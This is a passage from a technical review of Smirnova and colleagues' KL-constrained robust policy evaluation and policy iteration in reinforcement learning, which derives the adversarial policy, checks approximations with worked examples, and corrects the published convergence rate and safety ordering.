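Smirnova and colleagues start by defining what a cautious evaluation should achieve. The estimate may fall short of the exact result by a limited error, but it may not exceed it. For a single application of the Bellman operator to a value function $V$, an estimate $\tilde V$ has to satisfy

$$0\ \le\ (T^\pi V)(s)-\tilde V(s)\ \le\ \delta(s)\qquad\text{in every state }s.$$

They then define an operator that meets this requirement. Its uncertainty set is a KL ball around the policy in each state,

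$$\mathcal U_\epsilon(\pi)=\big\{\tilde\pi\ :\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\epsilon(s)\ \text{in every state }s\big\},$$

and the operator takes the lowest value over the ball:

$$(T^\pi_\epsilon V)(s)=\min_{\tilde\pi\in\,\mathcal U_\epsilon(\pi)}\ \sum_a\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_V(s,a).$$

The policy is at distance zero from itself, so it always belongs to its own ball, and $T^\pi_\epsilon V\le T^\pi V$. This inequality is certain, whereas an agent using a transition set built from data can only be 95% or 99% confident of the corresponding one. However, both sides use the same $Q_V$, so the inequality does not account for errors in the rewards or transition model behind $Q_V$.

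The gap also has an upper limit. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation in terms of KL divergence, implies that the adversary can move at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ of the probability. If the best and worst Q-values in a state differ by $R$, the gap is therefore at most $R\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. The error $\delta$ and the radius $\epsilon$ are different quantities. In the example, a radius of 0.01 lowers the value by 0.45, and to halve a small gap the agent has to cut the radius to a quarter.

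The ball restricts each state separately, so the arguments for rectangular transition sets also show that this operator is monotone and a contraction, and that its fixed point $U^\pi_\epsilon$ is a lower bound on $V^\pi$. The fixed point is also the ordinary value of what Smirnova and colleagues call the adversarial policy, which follows the worst action distribution in the ball at every state.

The losses at each step add up. Suppose that there is only one state, the good action gives a reward of 1, the bad action gives 0, and $\gamma=0.9$. The policy's average reward is 0.9 per step, so its value is 9. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary reduces the average reward to 0.743 (calculated below) and the value to 7.43. A loss of 0.157 per step therefore lowers the value by 1.57, ten times as much.

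The transition probabilities under a policy are an average over actions, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, so an adversary that chooses the actions can change only the weights. If no available action can make the robot fall in the model, no adversarial policy can either.

The operator makes the agent avoid states where a poor choice of action loses a lot of value. The example state has an ordinary value of 9, so an agent would choose it over a state where both actions are worth 8. At a radius of 0.1, the example state's robust value is 7.43 and the other state's is still 8, so the agent prefers the other state, where it can explore without losing much.

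### The adversarial policy

To find the minimum in one state, drop $s$ from the notation and attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the constraint. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\tilde\pi,\lambda)=\sum_a\tilde\pi(a)\,Q(a)+\lambda\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi)-\epsilon\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda>0$, define

$$\pi^A_\lambda(a)=\frac{\pi(a)\,e^{-Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda},\qquad Z_\lambda=\sum_a\pi(a)\,e^{-Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

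Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms under one logarithm gives

$$L(\tilde\pi,\lambda)=\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi^A_\lambda)-\lambda\ln Z_\lambda-\lambda\epsilon.$$

Only the first term depends on $\tilde\pi$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\tilde\pi=\pi^A_\lambda$. The worst distribution is therefore the agent's own policy, re-weighted by a factor that falls exponentially as the Q-value rises. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a temperature. When $\lambda$ is high, the factors are nearly equal and the adversary hardly changes the policy, while at a low $\lambda$ the adversary moves most of the probability to the worst actions to which the policy gives nonzero probability.

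What remains is a function of $\lambda$ alone, and its maximum is the robust value:

$$\min_{\tilde\pi\in\,\mathcal U_\epsilon(\pi)}\sum_a\tilde\pi(a)Q(a)=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big(-\lambda\ln\sum_a\pi(a)\,e^{-Q(a)/\lambda}-\lambda\epsilon\Big),$$

where the expression at $\lambda=0$ means its limit, the lowest Q-value among the actions that the policy takes. The two sides are equal because the problem is convex and the policy itself lies strictly inside the ball. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, had shown that optimisation against a KL ball reduces to a single convex minimisation, and Smirnova and colleagues apply this to policies. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses the same formula for KL sets of transition models, with the values of the next states in place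 of the Q-values of the actions.

### From the radius to λ

Flipping the sign turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$g(\lambda)=\lambda\epsilon+\lambda\ln\sum_a\pi(a)\,e^{-Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

This function is convex, and its derivative is $\epsilon-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^A_\lambda\,\|\,\pi)$, so the minimizing $\lambda$ puts the adversarial policy exactly on the edge of the ball. The divergence falls as $\lambda$ rises, so bisection can find this $\lambda$ however many actions there are. The formula for $\lambda$ in Smirnova and colleagues' paper omits the factor $\lambda$ in front of the logarithm, which an implementation has to restore. Without it, when no Q-value is negative, both terms rise with $\lambda$, and the minimum lies at $\lambda=0$ for every radius.

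With two actions there is a shortcut. Let $q$ be the adversary's probability of the bad action. Above 0.1 the divergence rises steadily with $q$, so the worst case is the solution of

$$q\ln\frac{q}{0.1}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.9}=\epsilon.$$

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) solves the same equation for an action with two possible next states. The robust value is then $10(1-q)$, and $\lambda$ follows from the ratio of the two adversarial probabilities:

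$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{10/\lambda}.$$

| Radius $\epsilon$ | Adversary's probability of the bad action | $\lambda$ | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | infinite | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.145 | 23.7 | 8.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.257 | 8.8 | 7.43 |
| 1 | 0.689 | 3.3 | 3.11 |

At a radius of $\ln 10\approx2.30$ or more, the adversary can choose the bad action with certainty, so the robust value is 0. This threshold depends on the policy. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) works out the ball around a fifty-fifty distribution, which contains every distribution over the two outcomes at a radius of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The same radius can therefore be moderately cautious for one policy and completely pessimistic for another.

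The temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the one-state problem above, the Q-values differ by 1 instead of 10, so a radius of 0.1 corresponds to $\lambda=0.88$ instead of 8.8. If the units of reward change, a radius keeps its meaning, but $\lambda$ has to be rescaled.

An agent that uses the dual formula gets a valid lower bound even if it finds $\lambda$ only roughly, because the expression under the maximum is at or below the robust value for every $\lambda$. At a radius of 0.1, for example, $\lambda=5$ gives 7.03 and $\lambda=20$ gives 6.74, both below the exact 7.43. Averaging the Q-values under the adversarial policy does not guarantee a lower bound. With $\lambda=20$ that average is 8.45, well above the robust value, because the adversarial policy is still far from the edge of the ball. An implementation that re-weights actions therefore needs to solve for $\lambda$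 carefully, or at least err on the low side.

### The penalty for small radii

For a small radius, the robust value has a simple approximation. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of the Q-values under the policy. As $1/\lambda$ increases from zero, the adversary's mean falls at a rate equal to the variance, and the divergence grows quadratically:

$$\sum_a\pi^A_\lambda(a)\,Q(a)\approx\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^A_\lambda\,\|\,\pi)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}.$$

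Setting the divergence equal to $\epsilon$ gives $\lambda\approx\sigma/\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, and hence

$$(T^\pi_\epsilon V)(s)\ \approx\ \mu-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,\sigma^2}.$$

Smirnova and colleagues use this expansion to describe their method as a penalty on variance. This is the variance of the Q-values across actions, not the variance of the return. For example, an action that leads to a return of 20 or 0 with equal probability has a Q-value of 10, and an agent that always takes it incurs no penalty for the variance in its return.

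In the example, $\sigma^2=0.9\times0.1\times10^2=9$, so the approximation is $9-3\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. For radii of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, it gives 8.58, 7.66 and 4.76, while the exact values are 8.55, 7.43 and 3.11. The approximation is too high in all three cases, by a little at the smallest radius and by too much to be useful at the largest, so an agent that used it as a lower bound would overstate what the ball guarantees.

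The next term in the expansion explains the direction of the error. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) proves the expansion and gives this term as $\epsilon\kappa_3/(3\sigma^2)$, where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. $\kappa_3$ is negative when a few outcomes are much worse than the rest. In the example it is $-72$, so the term is $-2.67\epsilon$. Including it gives 8.55 and 7.39 at the two smaller radii, but 2.09 at a radius of 1, where the expansion is no longer accurate and errs in the opposite direction.

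The simple formula is too optimistic when bad actions are rare, which is the case that matters most for a cautious agent. It becomes too pessimistic if good actions are the rare ones. If the policy takes the good action only 10% of the time, the mean is 1 and the variance is still 9. At a radius of 0.1 the formula gives $-0.34$, which is lower than the Q-value of either action, while the exact robust value is about 0.01.

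The formula is exact in some settings. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) derives it for a chi-square divergence ball, provided the re-weighting makes no probability negative. The 4.76 in the example is therefore a correct worst case over a chi-square ball, though not over the example's own set. For KL balls, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) show in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the formula is exact when the central distribution is Gaussian and the payoff is linear. If a robot draws a motor command from a Gaussian policy and the Q-value is linear in the command, the adversary keeps the spread of the commands and shifts their mean by $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ standard deviations in the harmful direction. At $\epsilon=0.02$ the shift is a fifth of a standard deviation.

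### Boltzmann policies

The adversary takes an especially simple form if the agent uses Boltzmann exploration, with $\pi(a)\propto e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$ for some temperature $\alpha$. Multiplying by $e^{-Q(a)/\lambda}$ gives

$$\pi^A_\lambda(a)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\Big(\frac1\alpha-\frac1\lambda\Big)Q(a)\Big).$$

The adversarial policy is again a Boltzmann policy, at a different temperature. When $\lambda>\alpha$, better actions are still more likely, but less strongly favored than under the agent's policy. At $\lambda=\alpha$, the exponent is zero and the policy is uniform. When $\lambda<\alpha$, the order reverses and the worst action becomes the most likely.

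The example policy is a Boltzmann policy with $\alpha=10/\ln9\approx4.55$. At a radius of 0.1, $\lambda$ is 8.8 and the adversary behaves like the agent at a temperature of 9.4. At a radius of 0.51, which is the uniform distribution's divergence from the policy, the adversary chooses uniformly at random and the state is worth 5. At a radius of 1, $\lambda$ is 3.3, which is below $\alpha$, and the adversary takes the bad action 69% of the time.

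Boltzmann policies have some robustness even without this adversary. They are optimal for an agent penalized by $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between its policy and the uniform distribution. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves that this penalty has the same effect as an adversary that changes the rewards within a limited set. In a one-step version of the example, with rewards of 10 and 0, the penalty lowers the policy's value from 9 to 7.32. The worst change in the rewards lowers the good action's reward by 2.68 and raises the bad one's by 7.32, so both are worth 7.32 and the agent is indifferent between them. The policy earns at least 7.32 under every change in the set.

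Brekelmans and colleagues' adversary changes the value of the agent's actions, while Smirnova and colleagues' adversary changes only how often the agent takes them. They also affect learning differently. An entropy reward encourages exploration by making the agent value a state more highly if it offers several good actions. The KL adversary makes the agent value a state less if some of the actions it might take there are bad.

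Smirnova and colleagues combined the two in the first version of their paper (February 2019), which used the operator mainly to protect an agent from differences between training and test environments. That version has a second ball, around the distribution of states the agent visits, whose adversary raises the frequency of states where the agent does badly. For Boltzmann policies it requires $\lambda\ge\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, or equivalently that the exponent $1/\alpha-1/\lambda$ be at least 1. The adversary can then weaken the agent's preferences but not reverse them. No positive $\lambda$ meets the condition if $\alpha$ is 1 or more, so the units of reward matter here too.

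They tested the combination on a 20 by 20 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal. Every move succeeded during training, but in the test a move went in the intended direction only half of the time and in the opposite direction 20% of the time. Over 30 runs, the average test return was 0.252 for ordinary Q-learning and 0.213 for soft Q-learning, which learns a Boltzmann policy. The robust version averaged 0.284 with the smallest radii they tried, 0.257 with intermediate ones and 0.131, worse than both other methods, with the largest. The interval for its best setting (0.259 to 0.308) lies entirely within the one for ordinary Q-learning (0.166 to 0.319), so the robust agent was more consistent but not clearly better on average.

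The grid also suits an adversary over actions unusually well. A robot that tries to go up and slips down ends up where the action "down" would have taken it, so changing the action probabilities can imitate the slips. If a slip dropped the robot into a pit that no action leads to during training, no re-weighting of its actions could represent that slip.

### Deterministic policies

If the policy in the example always takes the good action, the ball contains only that policy, so the worst case can never include the bad action. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same point about transition models in which the next state is certain. For a deterministic policy, the operator is therefore the ordinary Bellman operator at every radius.

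The change is abrupt. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise a probability of one in a thousand to 3.7% and one in a million to 1.2%, but it cannot raise a probability of zero. The robust values of the state in these three cases are 9.63, 9.88 and 10.

In each state, an agent that maximises the robust value would put all its probability on the action with the highest Q-value, which leaves the adversary nothing to change and gives the highest value any policy can have. The best robust value of a state therefore equals the best ordinary value, and the optimal robust policy is the ordinary greedy one. With a worst case over transition models, by contrast, a greedy agent is still exposed to worst-case changes in the environment. The method of Smirnova and colleagues adds caution only for agents that keep some randomness in their policies, for exploration or because of an entropy reward.

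The same gap appears when an agent re-weights a batch of sampled actions instead of summing over all actions. In 35% of cases, all ten draws are the good action, so every sample has a Q-value of 10 and re-weighting leaves the estimate at 10. This accident was the reason for considering the worst case, but re-weighting helps only if the batch contains at least one bad action. An agent that knows its Q-values for all actions can avoid the problem by computing the sum exactly, since it also knows the policy's probabilities.

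*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) criticises KL balls around beliefs about the environment on similar grounds. As an agent grows confident, its beliefs concentrate away from rare catastrophes, and the KL adversary can no longer include them just when the agent is most likely to act on its confidence. In one of the paper's examples, with a radius of 0.25, the KL worst case stays close to the ordinary value. A Wasserstein ball of the same radius, which lets probability move anywhere but limits how much moves and how far, gives a worst case of $-345$. A Wasserstein ball over actions would include movements close to the policy's own, even ones the policy never makes.

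Another remedy is to swap the arguments of the divergence and require $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\le\epsilon$. For the deterministic policy, the adversary can then take the bad action with probability up to $1-e^{-\epsilon}$. At a radius of 0.1, this probability is 9.5%, and the value falls from 10 to 9.05. But the adversary can also take actions that the agent has ruled out for good reason, and the exponential formula for the worst case no longer applies.

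### Errors in the Q-values

So far the Q-values have been correct. In practice a learning agent has estimates $\hat Q(a)=Q(a)+e(a)$, and the adversary works with those. The robust estimate is the average of $\hat Q$ under the policy, minus the penalty. It therefore lies at or below the true value exactly when

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,e(a)\ \le\ \text{penalty}\ \approx\ \sqrt{2\epsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\hat Q)}.$$

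The penalty depends on how much the estimates differ between actions, and nothing ensures that this has any relation to how wrong they are.

The failure is clearest when two actions are both worth 5 but the agent believes that both are worth 10. The estimates have zero variance, so every distribution over the two actions gives an expected value of 10. The dual formula becomes $10-\lambda\epsilon$, which is largest at $\lambda=0$, so the robust value is 10 at every radius. (Lam's expansion excludes this case by assuming that the payoff is not constant.) More generally, adding the same error to every Q-value in a state adds that error to the robust value. If the agent estimates 13 and 3 instead of 10 and 0, the robust value at a radius of 0.1 is 10.43, although the true value is 9.

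When the errors differ between actions, the result depends on which action the agent overestimates. If it believes the good action is worth 12, the ordinary estimate is 10.8, but the larger spread also raises the penalty, and at a radius of 0.1 the robust estimate is 8.92, just below the true value. If it instead believes the bad action is worth 8, the spread shrinks from 10 to 2 and the penalty from 1.57 to 0.31. The robust estimate is then 9.49, which is above the true value, so the bound fails. Mistaking a bad action for a nearly good one is dangerous for an exploring agent, and here it removes most of the protection.

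Applying the operator repeatedly removes errors in the starting guess for $V$, because the operator is a contraction. Errors in the rewards or the transition model remain, since every application uses them again. Suppose that each of two actions is equally likely to lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, and that the few transitions the agent has seen all went well. Without discounting, the agent will estimate the value of both actions at 10. A total variation set of radius 0.5 around the observed frequencies contains the true transition probabilities, and the worst case over that set gives the correct value of 5. An adversary that can only change the agent's action leaves the estimate at 10, because both actions look equally good.

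The bound of Smirnova and colleagues thus covers uncertainty about which actions the agent will take, with the values of those actions taken as given. Much of the overestimation described in the background section comes from errors in the Q-values, and the operator reduces it only where those errors happen to exaggerate the differences between the actions' values.

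## Distributionally robust policy iteration and its guarantees

Evaluating a fixed policy against the KL adversary gives a cautious estimate of its value. Smirnova and colleagues use this evaluation in modified policy iteration and shrink the adversary's radius as the agent gains experience. They claim that the algorithm converges to the optimal value function and that its estimates stay below the exact ones along the way. A check of their proof confirms the convergence, but at a slower rate than they give. The estimates stay below the exact ones only under conditions that they do not state.

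### The algorithm

The agent keeps a value function $\tilde V$, a count $n(s)$ of its visits to each state, and two positive constants $C$ and $\eta$. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a policy $\pi$ that is greedy for $\tilde V$, as in ordinary policy iteration.
2. Set the radius in each state to $\epsilon(s)=C\,n(s)^{-\eta}$.
3. Solve the one-dimensional dual problem for the temperature $\lambda(s)$.
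4. Form the adversarial policy $\pi^\epsilon(a\mid s)\propto\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{-Q_{\tilde V}(s,a)/\lambda(s)}$.
5. Replace $\tilde V$ with $T^{\pi^\epsilon}\tilde V$.

Smirnova and colleagues set $C=1$ and $\eta=0.5$ in their experiments. In the state from the last section, the Q-values are 10 and 0, and the policy picks the bad action 10% of the time. With these constants, the state's radius is 1 after one visit, 0.1 after a hundred and 0.01 after ten thousand. If the Q-values stay the same, the state's robust value rises from 3.11 to 7.43 to 8.55, towards the ordinary value of 9.

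Only the evaluation step is robust. The greedy step ranks actions by their ordinary Q-values, without using the ball. The adversary affects this ranking only a round later, because an action's Q-value includes the robust value of the state it leads to. In robust policy iteration over transition models, by contrast, the improvement step itself maximises a worst-case value.

The published pseudo-code leaves some gaps. It starts every count at zero, which makes the radius infinite, and it has no line in which the agent acts or updates the counts. It also evaluates with a single step. The theorem covers the general scheme, which applies the operator $m$ times:

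$$\pi_{t+1}\ \text{greedy for}\ \tilde V_t,\qquad \tilde V_{t+1}=\big(T^{\pi^{\epsilon}_{t+1}}\big)^m\,\tilde V_t .$$

Smirnova and colleagues also give an entropy-regularised version. The agent uses a Boltzmann policy at temperature $\alpha$ instead of a greedy one, and the evaluation adds $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, to the reward at every step. This follows the general framework of *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019), which subtracts a convex function of the policy from the Bellman operator and shows that the result is still monotone and a contraction. The function is usually negative entropy.

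### The theorem

For the theorem, Smirnova and colleagues change the radius slightly. With $S$ states, after $t$ rounds,

$$\epsilon_t(s)=\begin{cases}C\,n_t(s)^{-\eta}&\text{if } n_t(s)\ge t/S,\\ 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward, $V^*$ the optimal value function, and $\|\cdot\|$ the largest absolute entry over all states. Their sub-optimality bound after $N$ rounds is

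$$\|\tilde V_N-V^*\|\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\gamma^N\|\tilde V_0-V^*\|+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,E_N\Big),\qquad E_N=O\Big(\frac{C\,S^\eta}{(1-\gamma)N^\eta}\Big),$$

where $E_N$ is a discounted sum of the evaluation errors. Their safety guarantee is the ordering

$$\tilde V_t\ \le\ V_t\ \le\ V^*\qquad\text{in every round},$$

where $V_t$ comes from exact evaluation, without an adversary.

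### How errors accumulate

The proof treats the adversary as a source of error. Each robust evaluation equals the ordinary evaluation minus the amount by which the adversary lowers it, so a general result about policy iteration with errors applies. Scherrer, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) present that result in *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration and its Application to the Game of Tetris*.

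If the combined update were a contraction, every past error would simply shrink by $\gamma$ per round. For $m>1$ it is not, so Scherrer and colleagues follow the residual $b_k=V_k-T^{\pi_{k+1}}V_k$, the amount by which one more step of lookahead lowers the current values. Let $B_k$ be its largest entry (or zero, if none is positive), $e_k$ the largest evaluation error in round $k$, and $D_k$ the furthest that the values of round $k$ lie below $V^*$ before that error enters. When the greedy step is exact, their inequalities imply

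$$B_k\le\gamma^mB_{k-1}+(1+\gamma)\,e_k,\qquad D_{k+1}\le\gamma D_k+\gamma e_k+(\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{m-1})\,B_k.$$

The $m$ evaluation steps shrink the old residual by $\gamma^m$, and the new error then adds to it. In the other inequality, the first step of lookahead brings the values closer to $V^*$, but each of the remaining $m-1$ steps can lower them again by a discounted residual. Adding up everything that an error $e_t$ contributes to $D_N$ gives at most

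$$\gamma^{N-t}\Big(1+\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)e_t=\frac{2\gamma^{N-t}}{1-\gamma}\,e_t,$$

whatever the value of $m$. The error in the starting values has the same weight. Values above $V^*$ are easier to handle, because no policy's operator can push them up except through the errors. Altogether,

$$\|V_N-V^*\|\ \le\ e_N+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\gamma^{N-t}e_t+\gamma^N\|V_0-V^*\|\Big).$$

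Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, restate the lemma without the theorem's extra factor of $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ on the errors, but they also leave out the term $e_N$, which is necessary. If the algorithm starts at $V^*$ and makes an error in round 1, $V_1$ is wrong by that error, but the sum is still empty. Scherrer and colleagues don't need the term because they bound the loss of the policy $\pi_N$, which the agent chose before the last evaluation. Smirnova and Dohmatob's omission doesn't affect the rate of convergence.

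At $\gamma=0.9$, an error made in the previous round can add as much as 18 times its size to the policy's shortfall from the optimum, while one made fifty rounds ago can add only about a tenth of its size. Being very cautious at the start therefore does almost no harm to the agent's long-run performance. A constant error $e$, however, can leave the policy up to $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)^2=180e$ short of the optimum, and with rewards between $-1$ and 1 this bound is vacuous once $e$ exceeds 0.11.

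The 2019 theorem counts only the adversary's deductions as errors and assumes that the agent can compute $Q_{\tilde V}$ exactly, so it omits sampling error, which motivated the method. To include it, one would have to add it to $e_t$, and the values would then converge only if the sampling error also shrinks.

### The rate of convergence

How large is the adversary's deduction? For any value function $V$ and any two policies, Smirnova and colleagues show that

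$$\big|(T^{\pi'}V)(s)-(T^{\pi}V)(s)\big|\ \le\ (R_{\max}+\gamma\|V\|)\,\|\pi'(\cdot\mid s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_1 .$$

Pinsker's inequality bounds the last factor by $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and the divergence is at most $\epsilon$. If the values start within $\pm R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ they stay there, so one step of evaluation has an error of at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

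The published proof reaches the square root of the divergence (without the factor $\sqrt2$), but its next line has $\epsilon$ instead of $\sqrt\epsilon$. This makes the bound too small for radii below 1, and no choice of constant can fix it. In the running example, the adversary lowers the value by 0.45 at a radius of 0.01, which is 45 times the radius, and by 0.043 at a radius of 0.0001, which is about 430 times the radius.

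With $m$ steps of evaluation, the errors add up and the bound grows by a factor of $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{m-1}$. The published proof applies the one-step bound to all $m$ steps. At $\gamma=0.9$, this understates the error by up to a factor of ten but doesn't change the rate.

Since every positive radius is at most $C(S/t)^\eta$, the corrected error in round $t$ is of order $t^{-\eta/2}$. The weights $\gamma^{N-t}$ concentrate the sum on recent rounds (at $\gamma=0.9$, the last 22 carry 90% of the weight), and over so short a stretch $t^{-\eta/2}$ hardly changes. Smirnova and Dohmatob prove the general fact that when errors shrink more slowly than $\gamma^t$, the values converge at the rate of the errors. The corrected result is therefore

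$$\|\tilde V_N-V^*\|=O\big(N^{-\eta/2}\big)\quad\text{instead of}\quad O\big(N^{-\eta}\big).$$

Convergence still holds for every $\eta>0$, but with $\eta=0.5$, halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds rather than 4 times as many. The agent would have to shrink its radius as $n^{-2\eta}$ to get the published rate.

The constants are large as well. Take ten states, rewards between $-1$ and 1, $\gamma=0.9$, $C=1$, $\eta=0.5$ and $m=1$. Any two value functions in the possible range differ by at most 20, and the main term of the corrected bound is

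$$180\times10\sqrt2\times(10/N)^{1/4}.$$

It falls below 20 only after about 2.6 billion rounds. An error of $R_{\max}\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, linear in the radius, would reduce this to 81,000. These are worst-case figures and a real run may do far better, but a user can't determine from the theorem when to expect good values.

### Are the values in order?

The published proof of the ordering is one line, which appeals to the definition of the adversarial policy. For $m=1$ a short induction fills it in. Write $T^*V=\max_\pi T^\pi V$ for the ordinary optimal operator, and let the exact algorithm run alongside the robust one. If $\tilde V_t\le V_t\le V^*$, then

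$$\tilde V_{t+1}\ \le\ T^{\pi_{t+1}}\tilde V_t\ =\ T^*\tilde V_t\ \le\ T^*V_t\ =\ V_{t+1}\ \le\ T^*V^*\ =\ V^*.$$

The induction needs starting values with $\tilde V_0\le V_0\le V^*$, a condition that Smirnova and colleagues leave out. Starting both algorithms at the lowest reward divided by $1-\gamma$ is enough. Starting too high breaks the ordering. For example, if the best action in a one-state problem earns 1 per step and $\gamma=0.9$, then $V^*$ is 10, but an estimate that starts at 100 is still 91 after one round.

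For $m>1$, the definition of the adversary does not guarantee a cautious value estimate even within a single round. The scheme computes the adversarial policy once, from the Q-values at the start of the round, and then applies it $m$ times. This policy is the worst one for the first step but may be a good one for the next. Suppose a state offers one action with reward 0 that leads to a state with reward 10, and another with reward 1 that leads to a state with reward 0. The policy chooses evenly, and all values start at zero. The adversary favours the first action because its immediate reward is lower, and takes it 72% of the time at a radius of 0.1. After two steps, the policy's own evaluation is $0.5\times9+0.5\times1=5$, while the adversarial evaluation, which is meant to be cautious, is higher at 6.76. Solving for a new adversary before each application removes this problem.

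Even then, when $m>1$, lower values can lead to a better greedy policy, and so to higher values a round later. This happens in the two-state counterexample of Scherrer and colleagues from the background section, where the agent can stay or switch and only the second state gives a reward. Suppose one copy of the algorithm starts at $(-0.1,\,0)$ and another at $(0.1,\,0)$. The first copy's greedy policy goes to the second state and stays there, and after two evaluation steps its values are $(0.9,\,1.9)$. Because of the 0.1, the second copy's greedy policy stays in or returns to the first state, and its values are $(0.081,\,1.081)$. The copy that started lower is now higher in both states. The induction therefore fails, because $\tilde V_t\le V_t$ no longer implies $\tilde V_{t+1}\le V_{t+1}$.

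The outer inequality, $\tilde V_t\le V^*$, does hold for every $m$ when the initial values are low enough, because the adversarial policy is still a policy, and no policy's operator can raise values from below $V^*$ to above it. But this inequality is the less useful one for safety, which depends on what the agent's current policy will earn.

The difference appears in the same two-state example when the iteration starts at $(5,0)$, which is below $V^*=(9,10)$. The greedy policy goes to the first state and stays there, and one step of evaluation gives $(4.5,\,5.5)$. These values are still well below $V^*$, but they exceed the $(0,1)$ that the policy earns. Because the policy is deterministic, the adversary has no effect at any radius.

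A lower bound on the current policy's return requires more evaluation. If the agent repeats the robust operator for one fixed policy until the values settle, the fixed point is a lower bound, as the last section showed. There is also a cheaper test. If $V\le T^\pi V$ in every state, then monotonicity gives $V\le V^\pi$. If the inequality fails by at most $b$, then

$$V^\pi\ \ge\ V-\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

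In the example $b=0.45$, so the agent can subtract 4.5 from its estimates, which gives exactly $(0,1)$. The 2019 algorithm includes no such test.

### States with few visits

The cut-off in the theorem sets the radius to zero in every state the agent has visited fewer than $t/S$ times. If the agent records one visit per round, $t/S$ is the average number of visits per state, so the cut-off removes caution in every state with fewer visits than average, where data are scarcest.

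For example, after 1,000 rounds in a problem with ten states, a state with 100 visits has a radius of 0.1 and one with 99 visits has a radius of 0. If both have the Q-values and policy of the running example, the first has a value of 7.43 and the second has a value of 9. The greedy step then favors actions that lead to the less familiar state. This may help exploration, but it rewards unreliable estimates instead of protecting against them.

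Smirnova and colleagues need the cut-off for their proof because it guarantees that the largest radius shrinks with $t$. The values would stay finite without it, because an infinite radius only means that the adversary picks the worst action the policy might take. The convergence rate would then depend on the least-visited state. If $n_{\min}$ is the lowest visit count, the error is of order $n_{\min}^{-\eta/2}$, and the values converge as long as the agent keeps returning to every state. However, the theorem would then depend on how the agent explores, and a cautious agent may stop visiting some states. The pseudo-code omits the cut-off, so the printed algorithm differs slightly from the one in the theorem.

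### What the algorithm converges to

The greedy step usually returns a deterministic policy, which the adversary cannot change, so the scheme reduces to ordinary modified policy iteration at every radius. When several actions tie for the highest Q-value and the policy mixes them, the adversary still has no effect on one step of evaluation, because it can only choose among equally good actions. Theorem 1 holds in this case, and the values converge at the faster rate of $\gamma^N$, but only because the algorithm is not cautious.

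The adversary matters only for policies that stay random, and such policies generally don't converge to the optimum. For the entropy-regularised version, Smirnova and colleagues argue that Theorem 1 can be adapted to show convergence, since Geist and colleagues proved the same error bounds for regularised problems. Those bounds limit the distance to the regularised optimum. With $A$ actions and a fixed temperature $\alpha$, the resulting policy's return can be up to $\alpha\ln A/(1-\gamma)$ below that of the best policy.

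In the one-state problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\gamma=0.9$, a temperature of $\alpha=0.455$ makes the agent take the good action 90% of the time forever. It earns 9 instead of 10, a loss of 1, while the general bound allows a loss of 3.15. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2020), in *On the Convergence of Smooth Regularized Approximate Value Iteration Schemes*, say that regularization reduces overestimation errors but changes the original problem. Lowering $\alpha$ towards zero recovers the true optimum, but it also makes the policy deterministic, so the adversary again loses its effect.

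The entropy also changes what the adversary does. As written, the evaluation step uses the entropy of the adversarial policy, not that of the agent's own. For any action distribution $p$ and the Boltzmann policy $\pi$ at temperature $\alpha$,

$$\sum_a p(a)Q(a)+\alpha H(p)\ =\ \alpha\ln\sum_a e^{Q(a)/\alpha}\ -\ \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

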